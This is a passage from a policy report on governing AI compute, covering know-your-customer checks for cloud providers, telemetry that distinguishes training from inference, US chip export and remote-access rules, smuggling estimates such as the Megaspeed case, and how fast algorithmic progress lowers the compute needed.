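| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some providers do | Only by changing the computation, probably at a cost in speed |
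| Code, training data, settings | No | Does not apply |

The billing figures are the hardest to fake and probably the most useful, because they give the provider an upper limit on the size of any training run the customer could have done. The provider doesn't learn what the run was for. Customers can state a purpose, but the provider can't check it from power use, because training a model to design vaccines would draw much the same power as training one to design pathogens. The provider also doesn't learn how capable the finished model is, since that would take access to the weights or the customer's test results.

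Some providers go further and offer "confidential computing", in which the hardware keeps the customer's data hidden from the provider. The same technology might eventually help regulators, because a customer could use it to prove a single fact, such as which data they trained on, without revealing anything else. In 2024 Heim and colleagues considered this use promising but unproven outside the laboratory. For now, providers can see how much computing power a customer's training uses, but not its content.

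### One order, from identity check to refusal

Banks must establish who their customers are and report suspicious ones. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes the same duty for companies that rent out AI chips. It would apply only to customers who use about as much compute as it takes to train current leading models, and the government would review that threshold regularly. For each customer above the threshold, the provider would identify the company, its directors and its "beneficial owners", meaning anyone who controls the company or owns at least a quarter of it. The provider would also tell the government about high-risk customers, such as those who are on a sanctions list, have unexplained funding, or ask for far more compute than a leading model needs.

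Heim and colleagues made this check part of a larger scheme in which providers have four roles:

- Securer: protect the buildings, machines and networks, and with them the customer's model weights.
- Record keeper: store who rented which chips, and for how long.
- Verifier: check customers' identities and what they say about their work.
- Enforcer: withhold chips from customers who break the rules.

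Suppose that a start-up wants 20,000 H100s for six months, which would cost about $255 million at late-2026 prices. Suppose also that developers must notify the government before any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, much as the revoked American order of 2023 required. The order would go through the scheme as follows:

1. The provider compares the start-up's incorporation papers, directors and owners with government registries and sanctions lists. If a holding company owns most of the start-up, the provider has to find out who owns the holding company.
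2. The provider works out what the chips could do. At 40% use, six months on 20,000 H100s comes to about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so a single run could exceed the threshold.
3. The start-up declares what it will do with the chips. If it plans one large run, it must prove that it has notified the government. If it plans to train several smaller models or to serve a finished one, it needs no such proof, and the provider records the claim.
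4. While the chips are running, the provider compares their power use and network traffic with the declaration. If something doesn't fit, it asks for an explanation, as a bank might ask about an odd transfer.
5. If the explanation is unconvincing, the provider reports the start-up to the regulator, which can investigate further.
6. The provider can refuse the chips until it has the proof in step 3. Later it can slow the job, stop it or close the account. Heim and colleagues want formal rules for such refusals and a way to appeal against them.

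The provider would have nearly five months to notice a false declaration in step 3 before the run passed 10²⁶ FLOP.

The history of banking suggests that such a law needs enforcement. American banks had to report large cash transactions from 1972, but Egan and Heim recount that few complied until the government fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 in 1985. Customers then began splitting their transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting limit, and Congress eventually made that a crime.

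A developer could likewise spread its training over several providers. Heim and colleagues think this would be very hard for anyone trying to overtake the leading models. If the threshold is just above today's largest run and the next model needs ten times as much compute, the developer would need more than ten providers with enormous clusters. But the argument doesn't apply to a group content with last year's capabilities, since its whole run might stay below the threshold.

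*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a way to catch customers who split their orders among providers. Each provider would report every customer's total FLOP to the US Commerce Department or an accredited auditor twice a year, and providers would share information with each other. Egan and Heim warn that American antitrust law may restrict such sharing between competitors. A 90-day training run could begin and end between two reports, so this method is better suited to discovering violations than to stopping them.

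### Telling training from inference

Serving a popular model keeps thousands of chips busy for months, as training can, so a large order alone doesn't prove that a customer is training a model. The provider has to tell training from serving without looking at the customer's data.

Training and inference differ physically. In training, the chips work backwards through the network to calculate how each weight should change, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass that inference also needs. When thousands of chips train one model, they all compute and then exchange their results about once a second, so the cluster's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Inference has no steady rhythm because the mix of requests keeps changing. Numerical precision is less useful for telling the two apart. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025)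 notes that developers have trained large models with 8-bit numbers, although people sometimes expect training to use more precise numbers than inference.

In 2024, Heim and colleagues cited software that recognised AI jobs with 95% accuracy, mostly in tests on jobs the researchers had run themselves. They thought a 5% error rate might be too high when a mistake could mean reporting an innocent customer. Ansari wrote in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) that nobody had systematically tested such methods on customers who disguise their work.

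Researchers have since run three such tests. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as temperature and power draw. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cable of a single chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter measuring a whole data centre's power use.

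| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp | Kimpson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 1,404 real jobs on nine types of chip | 1,610 five-second recordings of one H200 | Simulated power use |
| Main result | 98.2% accuracy | 97% accuracy on undisguised jobs | At least 96% of undisguised training detected |
| Best disguise | 43% detected | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an extra rule | At least 87% detected within a day |

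The low figure of 43% is less worrying than it looks, because it comes from a test in which the evader knew how the detector worked and trained on a single chip. When Rahman and Tajdari spread disguised training over several chips, their software caught at least 99.6% of it, partly because chips that train together have to exchange a lot of data. This is encouraging, since a large run needs thousands of chips, but their biggest test machine had only eight.

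False alarms are a bigger problem for a provider with many honest customers. Rahman and Tajdari's software mistook other work for training about 3% of the time. Suppose a provider checks 1,000 large inference jobs and 10 undeclared training runs. If the same error rates held for whole jobs, the software would flag about 31 of the inference jobs and practically all of the training runs, so three out of four alarms would be false. A provider could tolerate this if an alarm led to a phone call, but not if it automatically shut down a customer's business.

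The two methods that measure power from outside the chip also have weaknesses. Gargiulo and Kulp wrote their extra rule for the one disguise that had worked against their detector, so the 98% probably overstates how well it would do against a new disguise. Kimpson and colleagues' meter detects a regular rhythm in power use, so other work with a similar rhythm can also set it off. Their simulation assumes a single job uses 90% of the data centre's computing power, which is more realistic for a site built for one developer than for a site that hundreds of customers share.

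Disguising a training run makes it slower and more expensive, though. In Gargiulo and Kulp's tests, disguise slowed training by 28% to 69%. In small-scale experiments by Kimpson and colleagues, the most successful disguise required 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same result. If this also held for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, it would add roughly $190 million to $550 million to a rental bill of $207 million. A state might pay that, but most private groups could not afford it.

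All three methods work without access to code, data or weights, so they intrude little on privacy. However, a regulator may not be able to trust the measurements. Rahman and Tajdari's result holds only if nobody tampers with the readings. A cloud provider is fairly well placed to prevent tampering because it usually controls the software that the customer's software runs on. It has less control when it rents out bare machines, and a government that distrusts the provider would need its own meters on the site.

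These checks do little about small renters. Egan and Heim accept that their scheme would miss less advanced models that already raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons, because a threshold low enough to catch them would burden far too many customers. Someone who only adapts an open-weight model can therefore still train privately on rented computers, but an attentive provider should notice an attempt to train a model from scratch that matches a leading one.

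### American attempts to require checks

A provider may prefer not to look closely at its large customers, since they are valuable. Apart from export controls, including a new rule from November 2026, American law doesn't appear to give providers a general duty to find out who rents their chips.

The Commerce Department came closest to creating one in January 2024. As the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explains in *Proposed Requirements to Mitigate Risks Posed by Malicious Use*, the department proposed that American cloud companies and their foreign resellers run customer identification programs to verify all foreign customers, however small, and report those who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. A government advisory committee on telecommunications had criticised the broad identity check as ineffective against hackers and bad for privacy and competitiveness. The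 comment period ended in April 2024, and in January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement. The department doesn't seem to have issued a final rule.

The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to controlled chips and punish violations. The department has said since 2009 that renting out computing power is not an export, according to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*. It therefore can't use its current export powers against a customer who only logs in to a controlled chip. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, as the law firm Crowell & Moring reported in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). The Senate's version covers only a "foreign person of concern"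 who uses a cloud infrastructure service. The Act was still a bill on June 25, when the advocacy group FDD Action endorsed it in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Even if it becomes law, providers will have new duties only once the department writes rules.

The following day, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar announced the Cloud Security Act. Current law generally bars providers from giving customers' records to the government, so a company that suspects it has a Chinese military customer may hesitate to report it. The bill would let providers report such suspicions voluntarily, according to *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026), from the Indian news agency IANS. But Moolenaar said it would require companies to verify their users' identities, and Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar's bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export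 controls for AI chips* (2026) also describes mandatory checks. The bill's official title, given in the congressional record for the *Cloud Security Act* (2026), refers to "exceptions for notifications" to the government, which fits the voluntary version better. The House referred the bill to its Judiciary Committee on June 30. Neither this bill nor the Remote Access Security Act appears to have become law.

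Permission to report helps only a provider that already suspects something, and one that never checks its customers will have little to report. All three measures also focus on foreigners, so an American group with bad intentions could rent chips under its own name without triggering any of them. Heim and colleagues therefore want to extend identity checks to domestic customers who reach the threshold.

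### Privacy, cost and customers who leave

Customers worry that a provider monitoring them for the government will eventually monitor more than it should. Heim and colleagues reply that identity checks and compute totals would cover only a few large companies, which have weaker privacy rights than individuals, and that the provider should usually keep its records to itself unless it suspects a violation. This is a reasonable answer at a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. It may not reassure foreign customers, though, since American authorities can already compel disclosure. In 2022 they used a surveillance law to order Microsoft to give access to at least 42,000 accounts.

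The privacy objection is much stronger if regulators also want to monitor inference. Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that identity checks suit a small number of customers with long training jobs, whereas inference consists of huge numbers of small requests, often sent by software. Checking each request would reveal what people ask. In *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) suggest that providers could combine several weak signals, such as a sudden jump in computation and an automated warning about content, before anyone looks at a customer's logs. They conclude that nobody has yet studied in depth whether cloud monitoring is commercially, technically and legally feasible. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, whose parent company sells cloud computing, so they have reason to know the obstacles but also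 a commercial interest in whether monitoring is required.

The cost of checking customers depends heavily on how large a training run has to be before a check is required. American financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022, but they have to check millions of ordinary customers. If a thorough background check cost $50,000, it would add about 0.02% to the price of a 10²⁶ FLOP run and 24% to the price of a 10²³ FLOP run. Small providers would also pay more per customer, because they can't spread the cost of lawyers and monitoring software over as many customers as Amazon or Microsoft. A high threshold would exempt most small providers, which don't have enough chips for such a run, but it would also leave their customers unchecked.

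Some of the largest developers have no independent provider to check them. Google trains models in its own data centres. Other developers have close financial ties to the companies that supply their chips, so both the developer and the supplier would profit from a false report. Heim and colleagues suggest direct inspections and whistleblower protection in such cases, which would make the scheme more like ordinary regulation of developers.

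Customers could also avoid the checks by renting in a country that doesn't require them. Egan and Heim noted this risk in 2023 and called for international standards like those against money laundering. Heim and colleagues go further and suggest that the United States and its allies could sell advanced chips only to countries that supervise their own providers. They acknowledge that this could hurt American chip companies, and that threatening to withhold chips wouldn't work if buyers could get equally good ones elsewhere.

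## Whether controls on chips and remote access hold

Threatening to withhold chips works only if the United States controls the supply and can find out who uses them. It largely controls the supply, because American companies design the best AI chips, and it has restricted their sale to China since 2022. But for most of that time, Chinese companies could legally rent the same chips abroad, and smugglers brought many others into China.

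### From export bans to sales with conditions

On October 7, 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring licences for exports to China of advanced AI chips, computers containing them and equipment for making them. BIS tightened these controls a year later, partly through *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023).

The rules measure a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is how many trillion operations it performs per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it uses. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Using 16-bit numbers gives about the same result. Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) gives the main limit as 4,800, less than a third of an H100's TPP.

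Since November 2023, the licence requirement has also covered sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. For example, an exporter needs a licence to sell advanced chips to a Shanghai company's subsidiary in Malaysia. Some exporters doubted that this still applied after a later rule was dropped. CM Trade Law (2026), a blog by lawyers at Crowell & Moring, explains that BIS confirmed in May 2026 that it did.

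The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025. The rule would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and, for the first time, for the weights of some AI models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

Policy on sales to China changed direction several times. Nvidia had designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with the controls, and Chinese customers bought almost $18 billion worth. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the US government restricted the H20 in April 2025 and relented in July, and China then restricted imports.

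In January 2026, BIS went further and opened the way for sales of Nvidia's H200, which computes as fast as an H100 and has more memory. It had previously refused nearly all such applications. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it now considers each one on its merits if the exporter meets certain conditions:

- American customers' orders must not suffer.
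- China may receive at most half as much of the product's total computing power as American customers have.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test each shipment, although it may test a sample of the chips.
- The buyer must check its own customers and keep military users from reaching the chips over a network. The exporter must give BIS a list of remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other countries.
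- A buyer that rents out the chips must not pass on model weights trained on them to anyone missing from the licence, unless BIS agrees.

The last two conditions resemble the customer checks that Heim and colleagues proposed for cloud providers. But the buyer supplies much of the information, and American officials will find it hard to verify inside China. Oddly, BIS may approve H200s for a company's data centre in Shanghai under the rule, but its default is still to refuse them for the same company's data centre in Malaysia.

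### The remote-access rule of November 2026

A company that only rented chips needed no licence, because BIS did not regard renting as an export. BIS had reaffirmed this view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Tan (2026) points out in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* that BIS could have attached conditions to the chips it licensed for foreign data centres, but had not historically done so. After Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, American officials began mapping how Chinese companies rented Nvidia chips overseas, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*.

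The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States if the supplier knows the data centre will provide more than 12 million aggregate total processing performance (TPP) to certain foreign companies. These companies, or their ultimate parents, have their headquarters in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

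Suppose that a data centre operator in Malaysia rents 1,000 H100s to an AI start-up in Singapore whose parent company is in Shanghai. The rule would apply as follows:

1. The chips have a combined TPP of about 15.8 million, which exceeds the threshold. The parent's location counts, so the start-up's address in Singapore makes no difference.
2. If the operator spreads the chips over two data centres that it runs as a single network, the rule adds them together.
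3. If the operator was already providing the service on November 19, it has 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence. Otherwise it may face restrictions on future chip purchases.
4. If the chips first served a Malaysian bank and the operator later offers them to the start-up, the operator needs a licence for the change of use. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that this applies even to an operator that took no part in the original sale.
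5. If the start-up uses the chips to recommend products or videos to consumers, the operator needs no licence for this service.

BIS reviews applications case by case, so the rule doesn't ban the service outright. The rule's introduction refers to a single "entity" in one place and to "companies" in another, which leaves some doubt about whether a data centre must add up the computing power it provides to all its Chinese customers. Morrison Foerster advises the industry to comment on how the rule adds up computing power, and comments are open until January 19.

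The exemption for recommender systems may be hard to police. ByteDance, which created TikTok, needs chips to recommend videos and also trains language models. The same chips can do both, so a provider would usually have to trust what the company says it is using them for.

A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them, because BIS thinks chips sent there are more likely than usual to end up elsewhere. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the required reports are filed. These reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips through overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). BIS can add countries to the list, and it threatens import restrictions and other penalties against governments that tolerate evasion.

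### What 12 million TPP allows

The threshold is easier to judge as a number of chips:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s.

At 40% use, these chips would perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days and cost $4.8 million to rent. But the rule has no time limit, so a customer could keep them for years. The next table uses the developers' figures for the DeepSeek and Llama models and the usual formula for the rest.

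| Training run | Time on 758 H100s |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, starting from an existing model | 8 days |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5 months |
| 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold | 13 months |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.6 years |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 11 years |
| Grok 4 | 53 years |

A Chinese company could therefore still train a model like DeepSeek-V3 without a licence, and it could easily adapt open-weight models. It could also run about 30 copies of Kimi K3, judging by the memory the weights need. But it could not train a rival to the leading American models on so few chips. Even so, the threshold is 47 times the 16 H100s in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty.

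TPP measures speed, so the threshold won't become more generous as chips improve. About 330 B200s, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, are enough to reach it. But the threshold will become more generous in practice if developers learn to train equally capable models with less compute.

Some known rentals are far above the threshold. Tan describes a Shanghai start-up, INF Tech, that used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia, and a $1.2 billion deal that gave Tencent access to 15,000 B200s from a Japanese provider. Tencent's chips had 45 times the permitted TPP, and INF Tech's had about seven times if they were B200s. Both rentals would now need a licence, unless the chips only ran recommender systems.

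A rental of 2,300 B200 chips could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, nearly five times what it took to train DeepSeek-V3. Tencent's 15,000 could reach 10²⁶ in the same time. Tan reports an argument that individual rentals may be too small to worry about, since 2,300 chips are enough to adapt a leading model but far too few to train a new one. That is right only about the very largest models.

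Nobody can yet measure how much the rule reduces such rentals, because existing services can continue until February. But two weeks after the rule took effect, analysts at SemiAnalysis forecast that the largest Chinese cloud companies would double their leasing of overseas data centres between 2026 and 2029, as Rogelberg (2026) reported in *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips*.

### Data centres on American soil

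The rule does not cover data centres in the United States. Tan explains that BIS has little power over them because selling chips to a company operating in the country is not an export, even if its parent company is foreign. The Remote Access Security Act would close this gap, but it is still a bill.

About 13% of China's remote access to American AI chips comes from data centres in the United States, according to a December report by the Center for Technology and Statecraft that Rogelberg describes. The report attributes most of this to ByteDance, which it estimates will be renting the equivalent of about 60,000 top Blackwell chips by the end of 2026. The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 10,000 to 200,000.

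Even so, the gap is large enough to matter. At B200 speeds, 60,000 chips could perform about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, not far below the estimate for Grok 4. Even 10,000 could perform 7 × 10²⁵. Some of these chips may serve TikTok's American business, of which ByteDance still owns 19.9%, and do nothing for Chinese AI research.

Tan thinks Chinese companies probably prefer other countries because American intelligence agencies can watch them more easily in the United States. That is also a reason to leave the gap open, since the agencies may learn something about what Chinese developers can do. But if the agencies find a dangerous training run, somebody still needs the authority to stop it.

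### The control on model weights that never took effect

The November rule also formally abolished the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights. That control would have required companies to get a licence before sending the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to many foreign countries. Open-weight models would have stayed exempt.

Abolishing the rule changed nothing in practice, because the government had never enforced it. The rule could have given officials a say before a company stored a powerful model in a vulnerable foreign data centre, though it would not have stopped a thief. The government now has no general export rule written for that purpose. It can still intervene against a particular developer, as it did in June when it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of Claude Fable 5. American policy therefore limits the chips others might use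 to train a model more than it limits where a finished model may go.

### Missing chips and Megaspeed

Controls on sales and rentals achieve little if chips reach China illegally. The best-known suspected case is Megaspeed, a Singapore company founded in 2023. By November 2025 it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, according to press reports that Epoch AI cites. That leaves some 50,000 chips unaccounted for. By November 2026, Rogelberg valued the chips that Megaspeed was suspected of passing on at $7.5 billion or more.

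The press has reported two suspicions about Megaspeed. The more serious is that it let restricted chips reach China, which the US Justice Department is investigating as a possible crime, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026). The other is that it sold Chinese companies remote access to its chips, as McQue (2026) reported in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*. Selling such access was generally legal before November.

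The government reacted slowly. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* cites reports that the Commerce Department paused its inquiry after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted BIS, and that it delayed action against Megaspeed for months. On November 23, after a scandal at Nvidia, the department put Megaspeed on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, which bars the company from American-made chips (Revell, 2026, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*).

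The listing covers Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Suppliers now need a licence to sell them anything subject to American export rules, and BIS will refuse applications by default. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) quotes the official reason, a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diverting chips, but BIS did not state that they had diverted any.

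### How many chips have smugglers taken to China?

Epoch AI used two methods to estimate how many AI chips were smuggled into China through 2025. It first counted chips that prosecutors or journalists believed had left legal supply chains, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. It also estimated dealers' chip sales inside China from the number of dealers and the size of their orders. The first method gave a median of about 530,000 H100 equivalents, and the second about 700,000. Epoch AI combined them into an estimate of 660,000.

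The table compares this result with two earlier ones, from the newsletter ChinaTalk and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. Epoch AI converted the CNAS figure into H100 equivalents.

| Estimate | Period | Median, in H100 equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
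| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The estimates are not independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of CNAS's method. Their rough agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. The ranges are wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI allows for a detection rate between 10% and 80%.

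The publicly alleged cases total about 282,000 H100 equivalents, and two of them account for nine-tenths of that. One is Megaspeed. The other is a US prosecution of several employees of the server maker Supermicro, who are accused of diverting $2.5 billion worth of chips. In the indictment, prosecutors explicitly allege that $510 million worth reached China and suggest that most of the servers did. A third case, Hao Global, led to a plea deal but involved only 1,776 chips.

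CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) concludes that smuggling has probably significantly weakened the controls. It estimates that smuggled chips provided between 1% and 40% of the computing power China acquired for training in 2024, with a median of 10%. Epoch AI's higher estimate implies that they provided about a third of all China's AI computing power by the end of 2025.

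A third is a serious leak, and it shows that the controls have failed to keep advanced chips out of China. But it also implies that China had only about 2 million H100 equivalents in total, including smuggled chips, which is little more than the roughly 1.7 million that OpenAI alone had at the time.

Smuggling also tends to scatter the chips. Together, 660,000 H100s could finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in less than five days, but journalists who investigated the Chinese market mostly found dealers selling dozens, hundreds or a few thousand chips at a time. Such orders can still be large enough to train a capable model. A Chinese appliance maker reportedly ordered about 2,400 H100 equivalents, which in 90 days could perform twice as many operations as DeepSeek-V3's training took.

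### Checking where a chip is

Many of Megaspeed's missing chips would have been easier to trace if their locations could be checked remotely. In the simplest design, a trusted computer sends a random number to the chip, which signs it with a secret key and returns it. The computer measures how long this takes. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a computer in Singapore receives the signed number within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres. That is too close for the chip to be in Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, which is about 2,000 kilometres away.

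A slow answer is much weaker evidence of a chip's location than a fast one, because network traffic can delay a signal even from a nearby chip. Regulators would therefore need trusted computers near where the chips are supposed to be, and somebody would have to visit when a chip repeatedly failed the test. The check also depends on the secret key staying inside the chip.

The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would require export-controlled chips to have some form of location verification. Exporters would also have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been diverted. The bill does not appear to have become law. In April 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee was preparing to discuss a package of bills on China's access to AI technology, according to McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*.

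Location verification could make smuggling harder, especially if it gave BIS, which already struggles to inspect exports, a short list of suspicious sites. But it can't show who is using a chip over a network. A chip in Malaysia passes the test even if its user is in Beijing, so location verification complements the remote-access rule but can't replace it.

### Whether the controls slow China down

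Supporters of the controls want to limit the scale at which China can train and run AI. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the controls have always been more about AI than chips. It estimates that training GPT-4 took roughly 25,000 GPUs and cites experts who think a leading model could need millions by 2030. If those experts are right, a few hundred thousand smuggled chips will be much less useful in 2030 than they are now.

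Opponents reply that the controls push China to make its own chips. Huang and others would rather sell to China and keep its developers dependent on American technology. Tan adds that once Washington imposes cloud controls, it can no longer use them as a threat, which might be more valuable later. China can also retaliate. It makes 93% of the world's magnets, which American weapons manufacturers need, and it restricted exports of rare earths after the United States extended its controls to subsidiaries of Chinese companies in 2025.

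Rhodium Group, a research firm, estimated how many times more computing power the United States would have than Chinese companies under two policies. In the first, large American cloud companies rent computing power to China. In the second, the United States enforces controls on smuggling and remote access and withdraws licences for H200 chips. The estimates for 2030 depend heavily on how fast Chinese chipmaking grows.

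| American lead in computing power | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | 2030, if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent to China | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Enforce strict controls | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict controls leave the United States further ahead in every column. However, this comparison assumes that American policy doesn't affect how fast Chinese chipmaking grows, which is what the two sides dispute. If opponents of strict controls are completely right, Chinese chipmaking grows fast under strict controls and slowly under renting, and the United States has a fivefold lead in 2030 under either policy. Strict controls would then have given the United States a larger lead before 2030 but left China with a stronger chip industry afterwards.

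Recent events cast doubt on the hope that sales will keep China dependent on American chips. Beijing restricted H20 imports after Washington allowed them again, reacted coolly to the offer of H200s and has required its technology companies to use more Chinese chips. It might have pushed Chinese chips less hard without the earlier American controls, but returning to free sales would not necessarily reverse its policy. Chinese chipmakers still have too few AI chips to export many.

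A shortage of chips does not stop research. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes how Chinese developers have competed in other ways. Their best models trail the American ones by months, a far smaller gap than the difference in computing power might suggest. The controls have been more effective at limiting how many chips China has than at preventing it from gaining any particular capability.

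How much the controls achieve in future also depends on whether Washington sticks to them. Between January and November 2026, Washington made it easier for China to buy H200s but harder for Chinese companies to rent the same chips abroad. Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is a muddled middle course, partly because each side in the dispute has gained and lost influence in the White House.

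### Renters from other countries

None of these rules depends on how dangerous a customer's model might be. A start-up with French owners could train any model on 20,000 H100s rented in Japan, performing more than 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP every four days, without coming under the remote-access rule. A wealthy sect or criminal group could do the same if it found a willing provider and had no parent company in a listed country.

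The rule might hinder such a group indirectly. Data centres must now find out who owns their large customers to recognise Chinese ones, and those checks may expose other false identities. But if a provider discovers a worrying customer from an unlisted country, the rule does not require the provider to turn it away.

The United States has now claimed the power to restrict what foreign data centres do with American chips, even after the sale, and it has chosen a threshold that providers can calculate from their own records. A future rule could use both to require checks on every large customer, as Heim and colleagues propose. For now, chip controls can delay a rival state's largest training runs, but they hardly protect against a private group that rents computing power in a country in good standing.

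## How fast the computing power needed for a given capability falls

Regulators who want to monitor large training runs have to decide how many FLOP count as large. Models trained below any fixed threshold will become more capable each year, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, although some of it comes from better training data.

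The cost of reaching a given capability falls faster than the number of operations needed, because chips also get cheaper. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training a program to recognise images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. AI chips doubled their performance per dollar about every two years, a fourfold gain over that period. Better methods halved the number of operations needed about every nine months, a fortyfold gain. Together these explain a 160-fold fall in cost, close to the actual 200-fold fall. Only the better methods would have affected a limit set in FLOP, since a cheaper chip doesn't change how many operations a training run takes.

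### Measuring algorithmic progress

If an old method needs 10²⁴ FLOP to reach some level of performance and a new one needs 10²³, the new method has a "compute-equivalent gain" of 10. Researchers estimate how fast these gains accumulate by fitting statistical models to past AI systems, comparing successive systems directly, or running old and new methods side by side.

The best-known estimate comes from a statistical study, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). It used data on hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 to fit an equation relating performance to model size, the amount of training data and the year. The study found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold fall each year. The equation treats every developer's methods in a given year as equally good. In Epoch AI's *The least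 understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, the study's first author, concedes that this is false and that the true rate might be as much as nine times slower.

Comparing models directly needs fewer assumptions. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher, a co-author of the draft treaty, took models from 2023 to 2025 and measured how fast the least compute used to reach each score on an index of ten tests fell. The median rate was 16-fold per year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. For example, one of Alibaba's Qwen models beat another from seven and a half months earlier with about a tenth of the compute, a rate of about 40-fold per year.

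Outliers account for much of the figure of 60. For one score, six models released within seven months implied a fall of almost 30,000 times a year, which raises the average but barely changes the median. Scher's own overall guess is 20 times a year, with an 80% range from 2 to 200. A critic who called the method unreliable still forecast a fall of about 13 times over the following year, so the two disagreed less than their argument suggested. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used both statistical modelling and direct comparison. According to the Epoch AI essay, its main method gave 6 times a year and its direct comparisons gave about 10 times, with individual results from 2 to 400.

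Experiments give much lower figures. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) combined the published training recipes of each year from 2019 to 2025 with the public text collections of each year, and trained small models on the combinations. The newest data cut the compute needed by 12 times and the newest recipe by 3.7 times. Together they cut it by about 15 times, which is less than the product of the two and equals 1.6 times a year over the six years. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) removed improvements from a small modern model to measure what each contributed. All the tested changes since 2012 added up to a gain of less than 10 times, whereas Ho and colleagues had estimated 22,000 times.

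| Source | Method | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Experiments with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP | Pre-training, 2019–2025 | 1.6 times |
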